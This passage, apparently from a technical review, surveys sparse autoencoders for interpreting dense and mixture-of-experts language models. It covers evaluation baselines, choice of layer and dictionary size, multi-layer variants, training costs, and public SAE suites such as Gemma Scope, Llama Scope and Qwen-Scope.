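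SAEBench includes another kind of random baseline, comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better at probing but only slightly better at detection scoring. A latent can evidently have a good description even when the language model has learned nothing, presumably because the text contains patterns. Korznikov and colleagues present their own results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

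### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs, according to Chanin's summary. At that rate, about 20,000 of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536 would reappear in a second run.

The unshared latents may still be meaningful, because two runs can divide the same group of related texts in different ways, much as dictionaries of different sizes divided San Francisco into one, two or eleven latents. But a claim that a model "has" a feature needs support from more than one run. Similarly, if two SAEs for the same dense model differ in most of their latents, a difference between a dense model's SAE and an MoE model's SAE is not by itself evidence about the architectures.

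### Simpler methods for known concepts

Someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples doesn't need an SAE, because they can train a logistic regression directly on the activation vector x. An SAE's latents are computed from x, so they contain no information that x lacks. The latents could still help if they were a better starting point than x, particularly when labels are few or unreliable.

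Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage from SAE probes in four difficult settings: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Chanin reports that the SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression with scarce data, wrong labels and changed test data, where a ready-made list of features should have been most useful.

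SAE steering also has simple alternatives. One is to ask for the desired behaviour in the prompt. Another is difference-in-means, which averages the activations over texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction d in the steering equation. According to Chanin, SAE steering did worse than both in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues.

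Peng and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts. This is a reasonable reply to the probing and steering comparisons, because nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, and an SAE produces candidate concepts without labels. Seed instability also matters less for this purpose, since a second run can add more candidates.

The reply doesn't support the claim that the candidates are the model's own features. A good description is weak evidence for that, because SAEs trained on an untrained model's activations also score well. An SAE can suggest concepts to test, but each concept needs a separate check. For example, one can label new texts for the concept, then test whether a plain probe can find it and whether an intervention has the predicted effect.

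### Uses in model development

*Qwen-Scope* makes a more practical case for SAEs by using their latents to build and improve language models. Its toxicity classifier uses 5,000 labelled texts in each of 13 languages. The Qwen team used 4,000 of the texts in each language to compare how often each latent fires on toxic and on clean texts. They kept up to ten latents with the largest difference and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token.

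On English, the best layer of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B gave an F1 above 0.90. Half of the 1,000 test texts are toxic, so calling every text toxic would give an F1 of 0.67. Latents chosen on English texts also worked fairly well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. A tenth of the labelled data was enough for about 99% of the performance. The classifier is transparent because each positive result can be traced to a particular latent and token. But the team did not compare it with a trained classifier, though the same labels would be enough to train a linear probe. Based on the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, a probe would probably do at least as well.

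To address unwanted language switching, the team ranked latents by activation on a response that had drifted from English into Chinese. Suppressing a strongly active Chinese-language latent removed the Chinese text, but this was a single example, so the success rate is unknown. The team also added a loss term to supervised fine-tuning that suppresses language-specific latents. Showing that such training needs an SAE would require a comparison with the same penalty applied to a direction found by difference-in-means.

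The team also used latents to create safety training data for Qwen3-8B. They looked for safety-related latents that existing examples never activated, had a language model write prompts from the latents' descriptions, and kept the prompts that activated the intended latent. These examples covered 99.74% of the target latents, but high coverage is expected because prompts were kept only if they activated their target.

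The effect on behaviour is better evidence. Accuracy was the average of two rates, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It was 71.75% with 8,000 real safety examples and 78.75% with 120,000. A mixture of 4,000 real and 4,000 latent-guided examples came close to the accuracy reached with 120,000. Here the SAE helped to find gaps that nobody had listed in advance, which is close to the use Peng and colleagues recommend.

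The same report uses latents to estimate whether a benchmark has redundant questions. If a few questions activate most of the latents that the whole benchmark does, the rest may add little. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure based on how few questions preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Both quantities tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may explain some of the correlation. Size can't explain all of it, since GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, came out as more redundant than a benchmark with 3,000.

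### Choosing n and k for a purpose

Latents are easier to describe when the dictionary is large and L0 is low. In SAEBench, detection scores rose as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs kept rising up to 1 million. However, a low L0 also risks mixed features.

For concept detection, Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise across their metrics. In the work on incorrect L0, probing worked best at a somewhat higher value, around 200. Dictionary width makes little difference to probing scores, but when one latent has to cover a whole category, a smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE is safer. If labelled examples are available, a plain probe should come first.

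Advice on steering is the least certain. SAEs with a high L0 do better on RAVEL, but that benchmark changes many latents at once after a supervised search. None of these experiments identifies the best n and k for steering with a single latent. Prompting and difference-in-means take little effort to try first.

Most of this advice depends on results from one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters. On the smaller Pythia-160M, the metrics based on labelled concepts followed substantially different patterns, and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared. The link between width and higher description scores is fairly firm, since it holds for several training methods and for the separately trained Gemma Scope SAEs.

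SAEBench, the audit and *Sanity Checks* used only dense models, as did *Qwen-Scope* for its toxicity classifier and safety data. For an MoE model, the recommended values of n and k are therefore starting points taken from dense models, and researchers should test several values of each.

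## Choosing the layer and the point in the layer

The advice on dictionary size and L0 comes mostly from SAEs trained on the residual stream in the middle of dense models. SAEs can also be trained at many other places, because each block computes several vectors and a large model has dozens of blocks. The place determines what the latents can describe and changes what a given error figure means.

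### Where an SAE can go

Let r be the stream vector that enters a block, and u the same vector after the attention layer has added its output. With the normalisation step written out, the feed-forward half of a dense block computes

r_next = u + FFN(norm(u))

An MoE block has Σ g_i E_i(norm(u)) in place of FFN(norm(u)), and its router reads the same normalised vector as its experts.

| Point | Vector | What an SAE there can show |
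|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a block | r_next | what the model represents about the token at this depth |
| Attention output | Attn(r, earlier tokens) | what this layer brought in from earlier tokens |
| Feed-forward output (dense) | FFN(norm(u)) | what this layer computed from the token's own vector |
| Router input (MoE) | norm(u) | what the router and the experts can respond to |
| Summed expert output (MoE) | Σ g_i E_i(norm(u)) | what the selected experts added between them |
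| One expert's output (MoE) | E_i(norm(u)), only on tokens sent to expert i | what that expert does with its own tokens |

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs at all three dense points in Gemma 2, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Llama 3.1 8B. A point's name may not show exactly which activations the SAE reads. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, for example, read the concatenated outputs of the attention heads before the output matrix mixes them. A latent there can be traced to particular heads, but its direction must be multiplied by that matrix before it can be compared with a direction in the residual stream.

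Layer numbers are also easy to misread. Lieberum and colleagues count blocks from 0 and *Qwen-Scope* counts them from 1, so the residual stream at "layer 12" has passed through 13 blocks in the first suite and 12 in the second.

The three dense points seem to carry different kinds of information. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the attention SAE's error rises over roughly the first 100 tokens of a text and then stays flat. The residual-stream SAE's error also rises, but levels off more gradually. The feed-forward SAE's error peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while feed-forward layers do more local work, such as recognising short phrases.

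Researchers who want to trace a computation often use a transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder reads norm(u) and predicts the feed-forward layer's output from a few active latents, so it gives a sparse account of how the layer's input led to its output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, add a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip norm(u)

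The latents then only have to explain the part of the layer's behaviour that a linear map can't, and the error at a given L0 is lower.

### The points inside an MoE block

*Qwen-Scope* and the *RouterInterp* study by Lasy and colleagues trained MoE SAEs on the residual stream. We have to work out from the equations what the other points in an MoE layer could offer.

The router's input, norm(u), is the natural place to train an SAE for studying why a token went to a particular expert. Lasy and colleagues use the residual stream before the attention layer, so their latents leave out what that layer's attention adds before routing. An SAE on norm(u) would include it. Normalisation also brings the vectors to a similar size, so the very large vectors at the first position would no longer dominate the squared error.

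The summed expert output corresponds to the feed-forward output of a dense model. An SAE trained on it describes the layer's output but doesn't show which expert produced it. If the model has a shared expert, the experimenter also has to decide whether to include its output in the sum.

Training an SAE on one expert's output avoids mixing in the outputs of other experts, but it requires more text. With 128 experts, eight active per token and tokens spread evenly among them, each expert processes one token in 16, so collecting 100 million vectors for each expert takes 1.6 billion tokens of text. A model with 40 such layers would need 5,120 SAEs to cover every expert.

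An expert also receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose these are all computer code, and the expert's output contains a fixed "code" direction on every token. The SAE can store that direction in its bias without using any active latents, so the property that best characterises the expert may not appear as a latent. An experimenter could find it by comparing the bias vectors of different experts' SAEs.

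### Errors in the stream and errors in one layer

The two dense suites differ on which point gives the best SAE. In the middle of each Gemma 2 model, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three points, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the language model's loss more than the SAEs at the other two points. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

*Gemma Scope*'s explanation is that later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while a single layer contributes only a small part of it. Suppose a feed-forward output is a fifth as long as the stream vector, and both have a mean of zero. An FVU of 0.3 on that output is an error of 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 relative to the stream's squared length. The same FVU on the stream itself is an error of 0.3, or 25 times as much. Loss recovered is no better for comparing points, because its baseline is the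 loss after deletion, and deleting the whole stream does far more damage than deleting one layer's output.

He and colleagues, however, report that residual-stream SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B were generally better than the others on L0, explained variance and the rise in loss. They suspect that many features are spread over several layers, so each layer's output holds only a fragment of such a feature. Part of the disagreement may come from their definition of explained variance, which divides by ‖x‖² without subtracting the mean and so counts a common offset as explained, but this can't account for the result on loss. Both explanations are conjectures. Anyone who plans to splice reconstructions into a model should measure the rise in loss at the chosen point rather than trust either ranking.

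### What changes with depth

Before the first block, the residual stream holds little more than the token's embedding, and a dictionary with one latent per vocabulary item could reconstruct it with k = 1. After the last block, the vector passes almost directly to the matrix that produces the next-token scores. Most of what the model computes from context must appear between these two points.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Lad and colleagues for a similar account, in which early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers specialise in predicting the next token. It illustrates the change with two latents from Pythia-160M. A latent that responds to words for visual media is strongest in the early layers and fades with depth, while one that responds to expressions of time grows stronger towards the end.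 Two latents can only illustrate the idea, but *Qwen-Scope* reports a broader result that fits it. The Qwen team searched for toxicity latents separately in 13 languages and found that the overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers, though it was much weaker for distantly related languages than for close ones. Latents tied to particular words would be less likely to overlap across languages.

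Reconstruction quality also varies with depth, though not always in the same direction as damage. He and colleagues plot results for ReLU and TopK SAEs at three depths of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The values fall within these ranges:

| Layer | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 23 | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.54 |

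Explained variance is no worse at layer 23 than at layer 7, yet every SAE at layer 23 does more damage than any at layer 15. This may be because a late error acts more directly on the predicted token, which is also how Mendoza-Smith explains the extreme damage at the last layer of Pythia-70M. When He and colleagues applied their residual-stream SAEs to the chat version of Llama, only those at layer 31, the last layer, got significantly worse.

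Comparing L0 across layers reveals little about the effect of depth, because the designer controls L0. A layer whose SAE has an L0 of 100 doesn't necessarily have more active features than one whose SAE has an L0 of 50. A TopK SAE has the same k wherever it is trained. In a JumpReLU SAE, L0 depends on λ and on the size of the activations, which can differ between layers and points by several orders of magnitude. Lieberum and colleagues therefore scaled the activations at each point to a mean squared length of 1, so that similar values of λ would work throughout the model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the training penalises departures from a chosen L0.

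There is even less evidence on how depth affects interpretability. He et al. had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they compare the scores by SAE type, not by layer. *Gemma Scope* also compares ratings by SAE type, using latents from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. McDougall et al. scored latents at four depths of Gemma 3 1B and found that rarer latents were slightly easier to describe, but they draw no conclusion about depth. These studies give little reason to expect latents at one depth to be easier to label than latents at another.

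### Error by layer in two MoE models

Lasy and colleagues report layer-by-layer errors for two MoE models. For one of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, they trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 32 on 100 million tokens. The FVU rose from 0.007 at layer 3 to 0.024 at layer 7, 0.064 at layer 11 and 0.218 at layer 15, the model's last layer. Over 4% of the latents at layer 3 never fired on the evaluation text, compared with about 0.5% at the other layers.

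For gpt-oss-20b they used existing BatchTopK SAEs with 131,072 latents:

| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | FVU, k = 64 | FVU, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.077 |
| 12 | 0.172 | 0.137 |
| 16 | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.117 |

Reconstruction error rises with depth throughout OLMoE, but in gpt-oss-20b it peaks at layer 16 and then falls. The latents at layer 16 were also the worst at predicting which experts the router would choose. Lasy and colleagues suggest that poor reconstruction may be the cause, though five layers are too few to be sure.

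Within each model, the SAEs share a training method and dictionary size, so the trend with depth is reasonable evidence about that model. The trend is consistent with a residual stream that holds mostly token identity in early layers and more varied content in later ones. However, a few very large vectors could also produce an FVU as low as 0.007 at layer 3 if they supplied most of the variance there.

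We can't tell from these figures whether MoE models are easier or harder to reconstruct than dense ones, because neither MoE model has a dense counterpart with the same training data and size. Nor can we rank the two MoE models, because their SAEs differ in activation rule, k and dictionary size.

Comparing the OLMoE results with dense results from other work is unreliable. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) reports an FVU of 0.095 for Pythia-1B, a dense model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions like OLMoE's, also with k = 32. The four OLMoE figures average 0.078, which looks slightly better. But across Pythia-1B and seven other dense models trained on with the same SAE settings, the FVU ranged from 0.081 to 0.299. That range is much wider than the difference between OLMoE and Pythia-1B, so a gap of this size can't be attributed to architecture.

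### Choosing a single layer

Many projects train on one layer to save compute. Their choices range from the middle of the model to five-sixths of the way through.

Gao and colleagues used layer 8 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, three-quarters of the way through. They wanted a layer near the end because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for next-token prediction. Shi and colleagues followed this convention for their single-layer baselines, using layer 11 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there.

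Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, a 2025 post from an interpretability company, lists SAEs for layer 19 of the 8B model, with an L0 of 91, and layer 50 of the 70B model, with an L0 of 121. Both layers are about 60% of the way through their models. Goodfire doesn't explain either choice, but it tested the SAEs on steering, and steering at a late layer might leave too few remaining layers to process the change.

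McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, which lets users compare layers for their own task.

*Qwen-Scope* tests a cheaper way to pick a layer when labelled examples are available. For its toxicity classifier, the best layers on English form a fairly narrow band in the middle to late part of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. To find a good layer without evaluating a classifier at each one, the team computes for every latent f at layer ℓ

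Δ_f = P(f fires | toxic text) − P(f fires | clean text)

and scores the layer by its largest Δ_f. If the best latent at layer 10 fires on 80% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones, the layer scores 0.70. The layer with the highest score was usually the best on held-out texts, or very close to it. The team shows this for English, Russian, French and Chinese on both models.

The team also uses the same score to combine layers. They rank the layers, keep the best latent from each of the top few, and classify a text as toxic if any of these latents fires. The gains were largest for languages in which no single layer did well.

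For example, suppose three latents from different layers each fire on 60% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, independently of each other. One latent alone gives an F1 of 0.73 on a balanced test set. Flagging a text when any of the three fires catches 94% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 14% of clean ones, which raises F1 to 0.90. If each latent already caught 95% of toxic texts, combining them would add more false alarms than correct detections, and F1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.93.

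Real latents from nearby layers will often fire on the same texts, so the gain should usually be smaller. The reported improvement is for the best multi-layer classifier, and it would be somewhat inflated if the team used the test texts to pick that classifier. Still, the layer score takes little enough compute to try first on an MoE model, though the team hasn't tested it there.

### One dictionary for several layers

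Training a separate SAE at each layer makes it hard to follow a feature through the model, because latent 500 at layer 10 has no particular relation to latent 500 at layer 11. Lawson and colleagues instead train a single SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a model with 12 layers yields 12 examples per token. They divide each squared error by the variance, since otherwise the layers with the largest activations would dominate the loss. Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same number of tokens.

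Lawson and colleagues found reconstruction quality comparable to that of single-layer SAEs, but with k = 32, the reconstructions still raised the loss by between 0.35 and 1.48 across the eight dense models.

They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the stream carries information forward. To check, they measured how each latent's activation is spread over the layers. If latent j has activation h_j(ℓ) at layer ℓ for a given token, then

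P(ℓ) = h_j(ℓ) / Σ h_j(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′

Most latents were active at several layers over a large sample of text, but usually at only one on any given token. The variance in a latent's active layer was about 100 times as large when pooled over tokens as it was for a single token. For example, a latent that fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has zero variance on each token, but a variance of 9 when the two tokens are pooled.

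In larger models, latents were active at more layers, and residual stream vectors also change less from one layer to the next. Lawson and colleagues tried converting each layer's vectors to a more similar basis before encoding them, but this didn't clearly increase how much latents were shared across layers.

The result doesn't show that the model discards a feature after one layer, because the feature may persist but drop out of the 32 largest activations. The average length of the stream vectors grows with depth, so a contribution of fixed size becomes a smaller part of the vector. McDougall and colleagues found evidence that features persist when they combined latents from single-layer SAEs to initialise a multi-layer model. Simply pooling the latents produced redundant ones, because SAEs at different layers had found roughly the same concepts.

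The multi-layer model in that case was a crosscoder, which reconstructs several layers at once from one set of latents. In the *Gemma Scope 2* version, each latent reads from a single layer and can write to that layer and later ones, so it can represent a feature that persists across layers. Each latent needs decoder weights for every layer it writes to, so *Gemma Scope 2* limits the number of weights by covering only four layers per crosscoder. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains SAEs for groups of layers, a compromise between one SAE per layer and one for the whole model.

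Shi and colleagues' RouteSAE picks one layer for each token. Its router adds up the stream vectors from the candidate layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a score for each layer, and applies a softmax. A shared TopK SAE then reconstructs the vector from the highest-scoring layer, scaled by that layer's softmax weight. The router resembles the one in an MoE model but chooses between layers instead of experts, and the language model is unchanged.

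Shi and colleagues trained RouteSAE with 16,384 latents on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. At an L0 of 64, it found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs and had a 22.3% higher interpretability score. It also changed the model's predictions less than a TopK SAE at layer 11 did.

The learned choice of layer may explain only part of RouteSAE's gain. A version with random routing sometimes found more features than RouteSAE, though its count fell faster as L0 rose, so access to many layers may explain much of the gain. The feature counts also depend on a fixed activation threshold of 15. A crosscoder kept only about 200 features under this threshold, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not suit that design. The comparison of predictions may also favor RouteSAE, because it often replaces the stream earlier than layer 11, and on Llama 3.1 8B earlier replacements harmed predictions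 less even with ordinary SAEs. A fairer test would compare RouteSAE with single-layer SAEs at each of the layers it can choose.

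## Training cost and the released autoencoders for dense and mixture-of-experts models

Training an SAE for every layer of a language model can take several times as much computation as running the model on the same text. He et al. published their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B partly so that other groups would not have to repeat the work. Anyone who uses a public SAE has to accept the training text, dictionary size and k that its makers chose. Fewer public SAEs are available for MoE models than for dense ones.

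### A training run from text to finished SAE

*Llama Scope* describes its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Its training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, with the sources kept in their original proportions. Other teams used text closer to the language model's own training data. Lasy and colleagues sampled from OLMoE's pretraining mixture, and the Qwen team used in-house pretraining data, which outsiders can't inspect.

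He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens, added a start marker and ran Llama on it. They recorded the activation vector at every position in 16-bit precision, then discarded the vectors at the start and end markers. The Qwen team instead filtered out extremely long vectors.

The next step is to shuffle the vectors, because those from the same document tend to resemble one another, and a batch from one document would give the SAE little variety. He et al. kept a large buffer of vectors from many documents and drew from it at random. Whenever half the buffer was used up, they refilled it and shuffled again.

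Activation vectors differ in average length from one point in the model to another. To use the same training settings at every point, He et al. multiplied all the vectors at each point by a constant that made their average length √d, which is 64 for Llama 3.1 8B. After training, they folded the constant into the SAE's weights, so the released SAEs accept unscaled activations.

They trained TopK SAEs with k = 50, lowering k to that value from 4,096 over the first tenth of training. With k fixed at 50 from the start, some latents didn't begin to fire until about a third of the way through. Both schedules reached the same error, but the gradual one reached it sooner. They rarely saw dead latents and used no auxiliary loss. After training, they replaced the fixed k with a threshold that lets through an average of 50 latents per token, which barely changed explained variance.

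Finally, they used 50 million tokens of held-out text to measure the SAEs' error, the damage to the model's predictions, and how often latents fire. They accepted about 10% of latents not firing over 100,000 tokens, and aimed for fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. They also tested two SAEs at layer 15 on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training. Over the last 1,024 positions, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

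Implementation details can change the result as much as the choice of method. The original TopK recipe resets every decoder column to length 1 after each step, while He and colleagues let the lengths vary and took them into account when ranking latents. When they tried the original rule, explained variance fell by at least 0.05, as large as the whole spread among their different SAEs at layer 15. They suspect a bug in their replication. Similar implementation details or bugs could also explain differences between suites from different teams.

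### Storage and token budgets

A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8,192 bytes (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each). He et al. estimate that saving the activations in advance would need about 2 terabytes of disk space, with a read speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. Two terabytes can hold the activations for roughly 240 million tokens at one point in the model.

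They streamed the activations instead, generating them as the SAE needed them, and report that a single A100 GPU is enough to train SAEs this way on a model of that size. However, training a second dictionary size later requires running the language model again.

A suite that covers every layer needs a lot of storage. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and d = 4,096, one token's activations take about 295 kilobytes, so a billion tokens would fill 295 terabytes. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token. It has 48 layers but a d of only 2,048, so a billion tokens would fill 197 terabytes. The MoE model is nearly four times as large but needs a third less storage, because the number of experts doesn't affect the size of the residual stream.

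SAE training runs vary widely in how many tokens they use. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a family of small MoE models built with a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of rented GPU time, and its SAE has one of the smallest token budgets.

| Language model | Training tokens | Latents | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HobbyLM-500M (MoE) | 50 million | 12,288 | 4,100 |
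| OLMoE-1B-7B (MoE) | 100 million | 32,768 | 3,100 |
| GPT-2 small (dense), in the Switch SAE study | 820 million | 24,576 | 33,000 |
| GPT-4 (undisclosed) | 40 billion | 16 million | 2,500 |

The autoencoders for the two MoE models were trained on a comparable number of tokens per latent to GPT-4's, but on far fewer tokens in total, and the total determines how often a rare feature appears. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would occur about 50 times in the autoencoder training text for HobbyLM, 100 times in that for OLMoE and 40,000 times in that for GPT-4.

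Small dictionaries also seem to need more tokens per latent, because the tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew only as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If OLMoE followed the same scaling from the same starting point, 32,768 latents would need about 700 million tokens to train as far as the GPT-4 SAE did. This scaling may not carry over to a different model, but the OLMoE SAEs could plausibly improve with longer training.

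### The cost of training every layer

An SAE with n latents has about 2nd weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Mudide and colleagues estimate that training takes 6 operations per weight for each token. Running a language model without training it takes about 2 operations per active parameter, if one leaves out the cost of comparing tokens in attention. From these rules and the sizes in *Qwen-Scope*, one can calculate the cost of training one SAE per layer:

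| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, narrow SAEs | Qwen3-30B-A3B, wide SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | dense | MoE | MoE |
| d | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| n | 65,536 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Expansion factor | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| SAE weights per layer | 537 million | 134 million | 537 million |
| Layers | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Operations per token to train the SAEs | 116 billion | 39 billion | 155 billion |
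| Operations per token to run the model | 16 billion | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| Ratio | about 7 | about 6 | about 26 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and use the rounded parameter counts in the models' names. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B, with an expansion factor of 16, have the same number of weights per layer as the wide SAEs for the MoE model, with an expansion factor of 64, because the MoE model's residual stream is half as wide.

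Most of the extra compute behind the MoE model's ratio of 26 comes from making the dictionary four times as wide. At an expansion factor of 16, the ratio is about the same for both architectures. Architecture matters more when the number of latents is equal. With 131,072 latents, the ratio for Qwen3-8B would be about 14, against 26 for the MoE model, because routing reduces the compute needed to run the language model but not the compute needed for the SAE.

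All these ratios are upper bounds, because most of an SAE's latents are zero on any given token. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros in every major step except the encoder's first multiplication, which has to score all n latents before the SAE can choose k of them. That multiplication accounts for a sixth of the operations. If the other steps took no compute, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 for Qwen3-8B and 4.3 for the wide SAEs on the MoE model, so the ratios in real training lie between these values and the upper bounds.

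Memory is a separate constraint. Each token uses only about 3 billion of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters, but a batch contains thousands of tokens that need different experts, so all 30 billion have to be available. In 16-bit precision they take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B. He and colleagues put a full copy of the language model on each GPU and split the SAE between GPUs. Doing this with Qwen3-30B-A3B would leave only about 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

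An SAE with 537 million weights also takes up about 8.6 gigabytes of memory during training in 32-bit precision, including the gradients and the optimiser's two running averages. Training SAEs for all 48 layers at once would take more than 400 gigabytes, so a team with few GPUs has to train them for a few layers at a time and run the language model again for each group.

Smaller projects need much less compute. Lasy and colleagues trained their four OLMoE SAEs in about two hours on one A100. The single HobbyLM SAE takes about a third as many operations per token as running its language model.

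### Suites for dense models

The dense suites cover several model families and usually include every layer. The table gives the SAEs trained on the residual stream.

| Suite | Language model | Layers | Latents | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | all | about 16,000 to 1 million | varies |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 |
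| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-1.7B | all 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B | all 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-2B | all 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | all 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-27B | all 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |

The Gemma Scope row follows He and colleagues' comparison. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries exist for only some layers. *Gemma Scope 2* covers the later Gemma 3 models.

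Gemma Scope is the most useful of these suites for studying dictionary size because it offers many widths. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, with two widths at the same k for each of four points in every layer. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for dense models vary k at a fixed width.

Qwen3.5-27B is the only instruction-tuned model in Qwen-Scope, so differences between its SAEs and those for Qwen3.5-9B could come from the tuning as well as from model size.

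### SAEs for mixture-of-experts models

| Language model | Layers | Latents and k | Training tokens | Reported reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all 48 | 32,768 with k = 50; 131,072 with k = 100 | not in training section | not in training section |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all 40 | 32,768 with k = 50; 131,072 with k = 100 | not in training section | not in training section |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 131,072 with k = 64 or 128 | not in Lasy and colleagues' summary | FVU 0.037 to 0.232 |
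| OLMoE-1B-7B | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 32,768 with k = 32 | 100 million | FVU 0.007 to 0.218 |
| HobbyLM-500M | 8 | 12,288 with k = 32 | 50 million | FVU 0.016 to 0.025 |

Qwen-Scope is the largest of these releases, with 176 SAEs for its two MoE models. The team says it added the wide dictionaries to capture finer-grained features, but these dictionaries also use a higher k, so it is hard to tell what the extra width contributes.

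The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts an FVU of 0.45 for the narrow SAE and 0.35 for the wide one. Widening the dictionary alone would lower the FVU from 0.45 to 0.39, and raising k alone would lower it to 0.41. Because the two effects are similar in size, a user who found finer-grained latents in the wide SAE couldn't assume that width was the cause. The formula may not fit Qwen's models, but it gives no reason to ignore either change.

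The narrow SAEs are better suited to comparing architectures. The dense Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B both have d = 2,048 and SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 50. The Qwen team trained both sets of SAEs with the same pipeline. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B match in the same way. Researchers could compare SAE error on the same text within either pair, but the language models also differ in depth, active parameters and capability, so a difference in error couldn't be attributed to routing alone.

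The SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight MoE model, come from an independent release in September 2025. Lasy and colleagues cite them under the name Lin, but the release page, Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), credits Andy Arditi. The two sources also label layers differently. Neuronpedia labels one set of SAEs "11-resid-post", meaning the residual stream after block 11, which should be the same vector that Lasy and colleagues describe as the input to layer 12.

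Neuronpedia provides automatically written descriptions of the latents and examples of chat and other text that activates them. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, these pages show the SAEs filed under "trainer_0" in the download. Users can't rely on these descriptions for other variants, because their latents are different.

The two gpt-oss variants that Lasy and colleagues measured have the same number of latents, so comparing them isolates the effect of k. Doubling k from 64 to 128 lowers the FVU by 18% to 26%, depending on the layer. In each variant, less than 1% of latents never activated on the evaluation text.

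HobbyLM has 16 layers and 500 million parameters, 169 million of them active, and its SAE sits halfway through the model. Ganesan and colleagues report that the SAE explains 97.5% to 98.4% of the variance and has only about 20 dead latents. They looked at the tokens that activate the latents most and found latents for topics such as music, for groups of synonyms such as "ignored" and "overlooked", and for patterns such as "Table" followed by a number. This informal inspection doesn't establish how many of the latents are interpretable.

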